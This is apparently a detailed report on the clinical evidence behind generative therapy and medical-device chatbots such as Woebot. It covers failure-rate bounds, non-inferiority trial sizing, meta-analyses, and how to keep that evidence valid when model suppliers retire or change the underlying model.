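Two members of the study team read each generated reply after the trial. A reply failed if it gave medical advice, offered a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. None of the 2,207 replies failed.

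The reviewers marked four replies as undesired. Three were in Spanish, all to one user in one session, after the user had typed something in Spanish. The fourth went to a user who had said only that they were "hungover". Woebot replied that this often comes from drinking too much, and that it "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The reply broke none of the four rules, but few clinicians would approve it for someone with a drinking problem. A count of zero depends on what the reviewers counted, and the paper is not entirely consistent about the Spanish replies. Its results section treats them as passes, while its limitations section calls them a "guardrail break".

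Suppose the count of zero is right. Dividing 3 by the number of observations, as for Tessa's adverse events, gives an upper 95% limit on the true failure rate:

- Per reply: 3 / 2,207 ≈ 0.14%
- Per user: 3 / 81 ≈ 3.7%

A company will naturally prefer to quote the first figure. It is valid only if the replies were independent. But each user received about 27 replies on average, and these had a lot in common, because the same person was typing in the same language and often about the same problem. Statisticians call this *clustering*. It reduces the number of observations that a sample is really worth:

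effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of replies, *m* is the average number per user, and *ρ* measures how alike replies to the same user are, from 0 (no more alike than replies to different users) to 1 (all pass or all fail).

| *ρ* | Effective number of replies | Upper limit on failures per reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,207 | 0.14% |
| 0.1 | about 610 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | about 156 | 1.9% |
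| 1 | 81 | 3.7% |

Nobody can estimate *ρ* for failures that never happened, but the undesired replies suggest *ρ* is not zero. If four such replies had been distributed at random among 81 equally active users, the chance that at least three would have gone to the same user is about 1 in 1,700.

The limit of 3.7% of users holds whatever the value of *ρ*. If failures were independent and 0.14% of replies failed, the figure would be almost the same, with about 3.6% of users seeing at least one failure in 27 replies. The safety case should therefore quote 3.7% of users over two weeks. In a product with 10,000 users, up to 370 people could then receive a reply that breaks the rules. To show that fewer than one user in 1,000 would receive one, a developer needs about 3,000 users with no failures.

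The result also applies only to the whole system and to people like those in the trial, which excluded anyone who had a plan or intent to end their life or had attempted suicide in the previous year. Even so, the first classifier flagged at least one message from roughly a quarter of the generative group, and those messages never reached the model. A developer who copied Woebot's prompts but not its classifiers could not claim the same result.

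### How large a bridging study has to be

Suppose a developer wants to show that a generative Woebot relieves depression as well as the rule-based one. Finding no significant difference between them isn't enough, because a study of six people would almost certainly find none even if the generative version were worse. The usual solution is a *non-inferiority trial*, in which the developer decides in advance the largest loss of benefit that would be acceptable, called the margin. The generative version passes if every value in the confidence interval for the difference is better than a loss of that size.

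The original evidence is a trial by Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety*, which found an effect of 0.44 standard deviations on depression. A developer might decide to preserve at least half of this, which gives a margin of 0.22. The number of people needed in each group is then

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.22² ≈ 324

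With the 1.96, a version that is worse by the full margin has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing if the two versions are equally good. The trial needs about 650 people in total, or about 780 if 17% drop out, as in the 2017 trial.

With 80 people in each group, about as many as Woebot Health had, the same formula gives a margin of 0.44, equal to the entire original effect. So even if the company had measured depression and found the same average in both groups, it could not have been confident that the generative version kept half the benefit.

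Another weakness of non-inferiority trials is that careless work can help the developer. In an ordinary trial, it usually makes the treatment look less effective, so the developer has a reason to avoid it. But if half of each group in a non-inferiority trial stops using the chatbot in the first week, the two groups will look alike even if one version is worse. The developer should therefore report results both for everyone randomised and for those who used the product as intended, and the new version should meet the non-inferiority criterion in both analyses.

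### Whether the original effect can supply a margin

The calculation above uses 0.44 as the true effect of the 2017 Woebot, but that figure came from a small trial. Fitzpatrick and colleagues randomised 70 students to two weeks with Woebot (34) or a government e-book about depression (36). That version of Woebot followed a decision tree and used some language processing to choose branches. Participants knew which group they were in. In the Woebot group 9% dropped out, compared with 31% in the e-book group, and the researchers filled in the missing scores statistically.

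At the end, the average score on the nine-item depression questionnaire was 11.14 in the Woebot group and 13.67 in the e-book group. Anxiety did not differ between them. The paper gives no confidence interval for the effect size, a gap that Im and Woo (2025), in *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, also record in their review. But the standard errors of the two averages, 0.71 and 0.81, are enough to estimate one:

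- The difference is 2.5 points out of 27, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 4.6.
- If we ignore the adjustment for baseline scores and use only the effect size and the number of people, the interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.91 standard deviations.

The true benefit could therefore have been very small or absent. A cautious margin starts from the lower end of the interval, because that is the benefit the trial established. The lower limit of 0.4 points is about 0.07 standard deviations, and testing whether half of that is preserved would take nearly 12,000 people in each group. In the second calculation, the lower limit is below zero, so the trial established no benefit to preserve. Either way, the 2017 trial does not support a usable margin.

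The same calculation for Tessa and the insulin assistant on a smart speaker shows how much depends on the original result:

| Original result | People per group, starting from the estimate | People per group, starting from the lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Woebot, depression: 0.44 (lower limit about 0.07) | 324 | Nearly 12,000 |
| Tessa, concern about weight and shape: 0.20 (lower limit about 0.05) | About 1,600 | More than 20,000 |
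| Insulin assistant, share with glucose under control: 56 points (lower limit 21) | About 30 | About 220 |

Each row assumes that the new version must preserve half the benefit. Tessa's lower limit is a rough estimate from the size of its trial. For the insulin assistant, we assume that 81% of patients in both groups would control their glucose, as in the original voice group. That trial had 32 participants, fewer than half as many as the 2017 Woebot trial, but its effect was so large that even the lower limit leaves a useful margin.

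When the original effect is weak or uncertain, testing the new version against the original comparison, the e-book, can take fewer participants. Detecting an effect of 0.44 with the same power takes about 81 people in each group, or about 250 if the true effect is 0.25. Such a trial provides direct evidence of whether the wrapped system works, so the 2017 result no longer matters much. It does not show whether patients would have done better with the rule-based version, so a developer who also sells that version should add it as a third group.

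Using a margin from an old trial also means assuming that the rule-based version would work as well today as it did then. The students in the 2017 trial were 22 on average, while the two groups in the 2025 trial averaged 42 and 46. The product had also changed from a chatbot in a messaging app to a standalone app. A third group that gets only the e-book would test this assumption directly.

### Comparing chatbots across separate trials

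A developer with no bridging study may turn to meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression symptoms*, pooled ten trials with 1,301 participants. They divided the chatbots into retrieval-based ones, which choose from prepared replies, and generative ones. Negative numbers mean less depression than in the comparison group:

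| | Trials | Effect on depression | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-based | 8 | −0.25 | −0.38 to −0.13 |
| Generative | 2 | −0.27 | −0.49 to −0.05 |

The two effects are nearly identical, and the test for a difference gave a *P* value of 0.93. As Yuan and colleagues recognise, this does not establish that generated text works just as well. Combining the intervals for the two effects gives a 95% interval for the difference that runs from 0.27 in favour of the generative chatbots to 0.23 against them. The data are therefore compatible with no difference, but also with a loss of 0.23, which would remove almost the whole benefit of a retrieval-based chatbot.

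The true uncertainty is greater still. Yuan and colleagues report an overall effect of −0.40, which cannot be an average of the subgroup effects, −0.25 and −0.27. The subgroup figures seem to come from a simpler calculation that assumes every trial in a subgroup measured the same effect. That assumption is poor for the retrieval-based trials, where about 73% of the variation in results was not due to chance.

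These trials differ in many ways besides the type of chatbot. The retrieval-based trials included new mothers in the United States, adults in Malawi and people with panic symptoms in Korea, while both generative trials took place in China. What the chatbot was compared with also seems to have mattered more than the type of chatbot, since the effect was −0.53 in trials that compared it with a book and −0.09 in those that compared it with conventional care.

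The label "generative" also covers very different systems. One of the two trials tested XiaoE, a chatbot for Chinese students. *Mental Health Chatbot for Young Adults With Depressive Symptoms* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022), which reported that trial, appeared nine days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the trial's result is poor evidence about a product built on a current foundation model.

Other meta-analyses reach different conclusions about the pattern, but they also find little evidence. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms*, found only three trials of language-model chatbots that measured depression. The estimated difference was 0.095 in favour of the language models, with an interval from 0.754 in their favour to 0.565 against them. Du and colleagues call the difference "not practically significant".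 The estimate is small, but the interval includes a loss of 0.565, which is more than twice the benefit they found for rule-based chatbots (0.266). In their abstract, they write more cautiously that robust evidence for the language-model chatbots is lacking.

Among adolescents and young adults, *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* did find a significant difference between types of chatbot. Retrieval-based chatbots had the strongest and most reliable effect on depression. Generative ones had a potentially large effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to be significant. A developer could find support for almost any position in these three analyses, so none can replace a direct comparison.

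### Trials that answer a neighbouring question

Several recent trials tested generative chatbots on symptoms, but none of them compared a generative version with a rule-based one.

The best result comes from Therabot, a generative chatbot for people with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues randomised 210 adults to the chatbot or a waiting list in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. According to Im and Woo, depression symptoms fell by 51% (effect size about 0.85) and anxiety by 31% (about 0.84). Concerns about eating and weight fell by 19% (about 0.82). Participants used Therabot for more than six hours on average.

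These effects are much larger than Woebot's, but a waiting list is a weaker comparison than an e-book, and the participants were different. The trial is good evidence that a generative chatbot can help people, but it does not show whether a tested script keeps its effect when a language model delivers it. Therabot's developers tested the product itself in a new trial, and other developers cannot rely on its result just because their chatbots are also generative.

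*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 147 adults that tested whether the structure of a therapy adds anything. One group used ChatMind, a generative chatbot that follows solution-focused therapy, in which the client works towards small practical steps. Another group talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and a third got no chatbot. Depression improved by 0.47 standard deviations more with ChatMind than with no chatbot, and by 0.44 more with ChatGPT than with no chatbot.

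The direct comparison between ChatMind and ChatGPT gave a difference of 0.03, with an interval from 0.46 in favour of ChatMind to 0.39 against it. This does not establish that the structure is useless, just as the meta-analysis does not establish that generated text is harmless. Poor adherence also made the comparison harder to interpret. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. Among people who completed the study as intended, ChatGPT did slightly better on depression. The paper also gives two figures for how many people stayed to the end, 63% in the text and 48% in a table.

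If people improve about as much after an unstructured chat as after the protocol, their improvement does not prove that the protocol caused it. A developer who wants to credit the protocol needs a comparison group that uses the same model without it.

*AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with people rather than with a rule-based version. The researchers randomised 90 young adults with anxiety to a chatbot, a human counsellor or no intervention for four weeks. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 with instructions based on CBT guidelines. The counsellors were undergraduates whom the researchers had trained for three months and who worked under a professional's supervision. The counsellors posed as an AI, so both treatment groups believed they were talking to a machine.

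Anxiety scores fell by 1.94 points in the chatbot group and 3.57 in the human group, on a 21-point scale. When the researchers analysed all randomised participants, neither group had significantly less anxiety at the end than the group with no intervention. The human group reported more benefit from the sessions than the chatbot group (64 points against 54, out of 75), and prejudice against AI cannot explain that gap.

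Because this trial had a third group, we can see that it did not establish that either the chatbot or the counsellors worked. Anxiety fell with both, so without that group someone might have argued that they were about equally good, but two treatments can be equivalent because neither does much. The chatbot also had no session-by-session script, so the trial tested a model using the principles of CBT rather than one delivering a validated protocol.

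*Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a scoping review, describes a trial in which four weeks of Woebot was non-inferior to a clinician-led CBT group, but notes that the trial gave no effect size and reported no significance testing. Readers cannot check a non-inferiority claim without the margin and the confidence interval, so a safety case should not cite a claim that lacks them.

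### Choosing between a bridging study and a new trial

The choice of study depends first on what the model does. If it only fills in a form and patients see the same sentences as before, tests of its reading accuracy cover most of what has changed. A small randomised comparison can check the rest, mainly whether patients answer as often and as fully as they did. For the insulin assistant, the developer could compare on how many days patients report their glucose with each version. A new trial of glucose control would add little unless reporting fell.

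A model that rewords approved text can change how patients respond even if it never alters an instruction. A bridging study suits this case because only the wording differs from the rule-based version. Ideally, the study would measure whatever produced the benefit in the original trial. If the change in that measure is larger and easier to detect than the change in the final outcome, the study needs fewer participants.

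Nobody has established what makes chatbots like Woebot relieve symptoms. When Fitzpatrick and colleagues asked students what they liked best, 12 mentioned learning something, nine the daily check-ins and seven the chatbot's empathy or personality. The most common complaint was that it misunderstood them, which a language model may well fix. But the trial was too small to test whether any of these features reduced depression. A generative version could match the rule-based one on bond and satisfaction, as it did in the 2025 trial, and still relieve symptoms less.

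If the model chooses the steps or writes most of the replies, the study has to measure the clinical outcome. A non-inferiority trial is possible when the original effect was large enough, and estimated precisely enough, to set a margin. Otherwise the developer needs a new full trial, preferably one that includes both the original comparison group and the rule-based version. Either trial would be a prospective study, the most demanding form of clinical confirmation in FDA's discussion paper.

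Some changes call for a new full trial even if the model does very little:

- **The patients are different.** A bridging study in students cannot extend Woebot's evidence to people in hospital for depression, because the original trial did not include them either.
- **The original result was negative or too uncertain.** Showing that the new version is no worse than one that may not work gives patients nothing.
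- **The product makes a new claim.** Woebot had no detectable advantage over the e-book for anxiety in 2017, so a generative version that promises to treat anxiety needs its own evidence of benefit.

Open-ended question answering is the hardest feature to test in a bridging study, because the rule-based version has no answers to compare with the new ones. A trial of the whole product can still show whether people are better off on average with the feature.

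A non-inferiority trial with 324 people in each group would reveal about as little about rare harms as Tessa's trial did. A developer can gather more evidence by releasing the product in stages and having people read every generated reply during the first stage. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 would take 3,000 users, who would receive about 81,000 replies in two weeks at Woebot's rate of 27 per user. Reading them once at half a minute each would take about 675 hours, and a second reader, as in the Woebot trial, would double that.

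## Keeping the evidence valid when the model changes

A bridging study tests a wrapped system on one version of a language model. The supplier can withdraw that version, replace it or change the filters around it, and the device maker usually has no say. A rule-based version of the protocol doesn't have this problem because its text and branches change only when its owner edits them.

### The model in the Woebot trial

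The generative Woebot ran mostly on text-davinci-003, which Woebot Health used through Microsoft's Azure service. The dates below come from Campellone and colleagues and from the suppliers' own lists, OpenAI's *Deprecations* and Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 July 2023 | OpenAI announces the model's retirement, and Microsoft closes it to new deployments |
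| 17 July 2023 | The trial appears on the public register |
| 4–27 October 2023 | Participants join |
| 4 January 2024 | OpenAI shuts the model down on its own service |
| 14 June 2024 | Microsoft's retirement date for existing Azure customers |
| 23 May 2025 | The trial's paper comes out |

Microsoft's retirement date for the model applies here because Woebot Health used Azure, and the paper appeared more than 11 months after that date. Readers could copy the rules in the prompts and the design of the checks, but they could not run them on the model that had written 2,207 replies without a recorded failure. The suppliers had announced the retirement before the first participant joined, so it was known from the start when the evidence would stop applying to an available model.

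OpenAI recommended gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as the successor. OpenAI's 2023 notice of the change, *GPT-4 API general availability*, describes the model as a "drop-in replacement", meaning that a customer can put the new name in the code and requests will still work. That description is not evidence that the new model would give medical advice as rarely as the old one.

OpenAI also scheduled the successor to shut down, on 28 September 2026, and suggested gpt-5.4-mini or gpt-5-mini as replacements. But gpt-5-mini is due to close on 11 December 2026, so a company that switched to it on the last possible day would need another model within 11 weeks.

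### Changes around the model

Providers sometimes replace a model but keep its name. In the 2023 notice, OpenAI said it would automatically replace four older base models, including davinci, with newer ones on 4 January 2024. A developer who missed the notice might have started getting different text without any error message.

The filters that flag harmful content change too. OpenAI retired its text-moderation models in October 2025. A replacement filter might block a message from a patient describing an overdose, or let through a reply that the old filter would have stopped. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) says that a foundation model can also affect when a product refuses a request and how it formats its output. Woebot's software checked that each reply had the right formatting tags, so a model that formatted its replies differently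 could have failed the check even when the text was good.

A developer's own guardrails may also depend on the supplier. Woebot's off-topic classifier was a fine-tuned OpenAI model, and OpenAI says it shuts down fine-tuned models along with their base model. The supplier can also withdraw the speech recogniser used in a spoken insulin check-in. OpenAI plans to shut down two speech-to-text models, whisper-1 and gpt-4o-transcribe, on 26 February 2027. A developer who uses either one will have to measure again how often the replacement mistakes "one eighteen" for another number.

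OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster retirement. But on 14 October 2026 it announced that it would shut down the remaining GPT-4o versions on 14 January 2027, only three months later, and it gave no reason in its list. HopeBot, the depression questionnaire chatbot, runs on GPT-4o, and the study comparing it with the standard form came out in 2026.

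Three months is too short for a large bridging study. Woebot Health recruited 160 people in 24 days. At that pace, recruiting 780 participants for a non-inferiority trial would take about 117 days, plus two weeks of use, not counting ethical approval and analysis. A developer should therefore keep the rule-based version, which has trial evidence, in working order so that patients can go back to it if the old model is retired before the study of the new one is complete.

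### A procedure for changing the model

The first step is to fix the exact model version, by using a dated name such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20 and turning off automatic upgrades. The upgrade setting is easy to overlook. One customer seeking help on Microsoft's support site posted details of a speech-recognition deployment set to upgrade "Once a new default version is available". Even when the version is fixed, the supplier can still change its filters, and the model's retirement date stays the same. Keeping an old model can also be less safe in one respect, because newer models are often much better at resisting prompt injection.

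Prompts, filters and classifiers need the same control as dosing code: a version number, a reviewer and a test before each release. A one-word edit to a prompt can change thousands of replies. The developer should store all of this in its own files, since suppliers close their storage and testing tools too. OpenAI scheduled its reusable prompts and its Evals testing platform to shut down on 30 November 2026. These controls cover only what the developer owns. Azure's content filter was one of Woebot's safeguards, but Woebot Health presumably could not keep an old copy of it.

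Before any change, the developer reruns a fixed set of tests on the old and new versions. OpenAI advises customers to compare the two models' outputs on representative requests before they switch. The developer has to compare the results case by case, because equal totals can hide new failures. If each model misreads a different ten of 1,000 test messages, the score stays at 99% while ten messages that used to work now fail. The developer also needs to save the old model's outputs, because nobody can produce more after the model is shut down.

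The same tests can run every night to catch changes that the supplier did not announce. Innolitics proposed this to FDA in 2024. Lenz points out that under US quality rules, a design change triggers retesting but a gradual decline in performance may not. Nightly tests would fill that gap. Suppose the nightly set has 200 messages and the old model handled all of them correctly. If a hidden change raises the misreading rate to 1%, one night's run has an 87% chance of showing at least one error. If the rate rises to only 0.1%, the chance is 18%. Repeating the same 200 messages also can't reveal problems with kinds of messages that aren't among them.

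The developer must decide what each result will lead to before seeing it. Otherwise, with the old model about to close, it will be tempting to explain away a bad score. For the insulin check-in, the rules might look like this:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The new model misses a safety-critical item that the old one handled | Do not release it; fix the problem and rerun every test |
| The upper limit on the misreading rate is above the figure in the safety case | Do not release it until the rate is lower or a new control makes up for the errors |
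| Form entries are just as accurate, but replies are longer or have a different tone | Run a small randomised comparison of how often patients report their glucose |
| The model now chooses steps or writes advice that code used to control | Run a bridging study that measures glucose control, or a new full trial |
| Patients report less often after release | Go back to the previous version if it still exists, or to the rule-based one |

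Such rules can miss a loss of benefit if the tests do not measure whatever makes the treatment work, and nobody has established what that is for chatbots like Woebot. They can also miss a slow decline. If each of five updates reduces the benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, each may look harmless, but the total loss is 0.25, more than the margin of 0.22 in the Woebot example. The developer should therefore compare each new version with the saved results of the version used in the last patient study, as well as with its immediate predecessor.

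The last step is to have clinicians read a sample of real conversations. This can reveal problems that no test writer thought of, but it is slow to find rare ones. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a serious failure and clinicians read 200 a month, they need about three and a half months to have an even chance of seeing one. In a product with 10,000 conversations a month, about 35 would have contained a serious failure by then. Clinicians are more likely to find failures if they read more conversations just after a model change, and every conversation in which a guardrail intervened.

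In its 2026 discussion paper, FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. Software can read every conversation, but it also creates work. The judge model that Lim and colleagues tested wrongly flagged about one safe transcript in six, which would mean nearly 1,700 false alarms a month in the same product. If the judge is also a supplier's model, it needs its own fixed version and retests. Neither clinicians nor software can tell from a transcript what dose the patient then injected.

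### UpDoc's change control plan

When FDA cleared UpDoc, it also authorised a change control plan for the app. FDA refers in its decision summary to six categories of change but lists only five:

| Category | Examples | A question for the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Default values and clinical definitions | Target glucose range, maximum configurable dose, definition of low blood sugar symptoms | Does the safety lock still respond to the right symptoms? |
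| Insulin products | New formulations, updated dose ranges | Does the app recognise the new names in speech? |
| Dosing features | Carbohydrate counting, sliding scales | What evidence supports the new calculation? |
| Interface | Spanish and Mandarin, new layouts | How often does the app misread numbers in the new language? |
| Data input | Apple HealthKit, new glucose sensors, voice commands | Do the values arrive unchanged? |

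Each change must pass all of its automated tests, and experts must review it. UpDoc has to keep the dosing logic deterministic and leave "core clinical decision-making" unaltered. Data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly, with no errors in unit conversion. The summary does not explain how adding carbohydrate counting leaves the core decision-making unaltered, and the answer is not obvious.

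These rules suit ordinary code, which should pass every test every time. A 100% pass rate is harder to interpret for a language model. A model that handles 99.9% of messages correctly has only a 37% chance of passing 1,000 different tests without an error. A company that insists on 100% may reject that model, rerun the tests until it passes, or use fewer tests. With only 20 tests, a model that misreads 3% of messages would pass them all more than half the time. A pass rate therefore means little in a safety case without the number of tests and attempts.

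The condition on dosing logic covers only the dosing code. UpDoc could switch to a model that misreads more of its patients' messages and still meet the condition.

None of the five listed categories covers replacing a language model, and the summary never mentions one. The summary refers to six categories, and the unlisted one might cover it. But another passage names the same five kinds of change, so "six" may be a mistake. UpDoc could try to classify a new speech model as an additional input mode, but changing the model behind an existing voice channel does not add a mode. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* stresses that companies must carry out authorised changes exactly as planned. For any other change, UpDoc has to judge for itself whether the change needs a new submission. A hospital can reasonably ask what UpDoc would do if its supplier announced that it was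 retiring the model.

A future plan could cover a model's retirement, which is foreseeable even if the replacement's behaviour is not. The plan would specify the tests, the pass marks and the results that rule out a switch. FDA has not decided how to treat such changes. The options in its discussion paper range from the company recording the change in its own quality system to FDA authorising it beforehand, according to *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026).

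### Less evidence before release, more monitoring after

A long study before release may seem less worthwhile if the model is going to change anyway. In its discussion paper, FDA asks about relying more on monitoring after release, which could mean repeating the benchmarks periodically, having independent clinicians review samples of conversations, and watching for declining performance.

Innolitics, whose clients would save money under this trade, supports it partly because evidence before release "can bankrupt companies". Other support from industry is more general. UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, praised the paper, according to MedTech Dive, but that is not the same as endorsing this trade. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks FDA to match both the evidence and the later controls to each device's risk. Al-Faruque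 (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reported that the device lobby AdvaMed considered FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated pathways.

Providers worry about who will do the monitoring. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance because the companies are best equipped to evaluate their tools. In response to an earlier FDA request, the American Hospital Association asked that monitoring focus on higher-risk devices and said hospitals lack resources, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA Adopt Risk-Based Oversight AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their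 products working well, but "that's not always happening."

People outside the device industry told the same outlet that they support more monitoring. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, also wants more oversight of chatbots that companies do not market for health. FDA's question combines more monitoring with less evidence beforehand, but supporting the first does not imply accepting the second. The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they offer competing advice.

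Evidence from monitoring can go out of date, just as evidence from before release can. A product that gains 250 users a month takes a year to reach the 3,000 failure-free users that would support a claim of fewer than one serious failure per 1,000 users. If the supplier then retires the model, the company has established the failure rate of a version it can no longer use. Pooling results across versions is reasonable only if retests show that the versions behave alike, so monitoring depends on good testing before each release. Relying more on monitoring and less on evidence from before release looks unwise to us for a small product with a dangerous failure mode. It is more defensible for a product with many users, failures that someone would notice quickly and a rule-based version to return to.

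FDA is already trying a version of this approach in Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO), the pilot that lets Limbic offer therapy by phone without prior authorisation while it collects data. Admission to the pilot does not mean FDA has found the product safe and effective, so a hospital cannot cite it as such a finding. The data could still become useful evidence if Limbic records which model version handled each call. Without that record, nobody could tell whether a change in patients' results came from the therapy or from a model update.

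### Master files on foundation models

Device makers often know little about the models they depend on. Suppliers could volunteer confidential information about a foundation model in what FDA calls a *master file*. In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to a drug application that refers to confidential information about another company's gel capsule.

According to Innolitics, a master file could describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care, its guardrails and the supplier's commitments to announce updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use.

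A master file would help FDA more than it would help whoever writes a safety case. Hall Render explains that it would let FDA's reviewers consider a supplier's information without the supplier having to disclose it to each device maker. Neither the device maker nor a hospital could quote information it had never seen. FDA also recognises that suppliers have little incentive to disclose.

Covington expects that formal FDA policy on generative AI could take months or years. Until then, a device maker has to rely on its contract with the model supplier. The most useful terms are advance notice of any change to the model or its filters, a period when both the old and new versions are available for testing, and a minimum time before retirement long enough for a bridging study. OpenAI says that some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date.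 A small company may not be able to negotiate or afford such terms. It could instead run a model with downloadable weights on its own servers, where no supplier can withdraw the model, but the company would have to maintain the filters and security itself.
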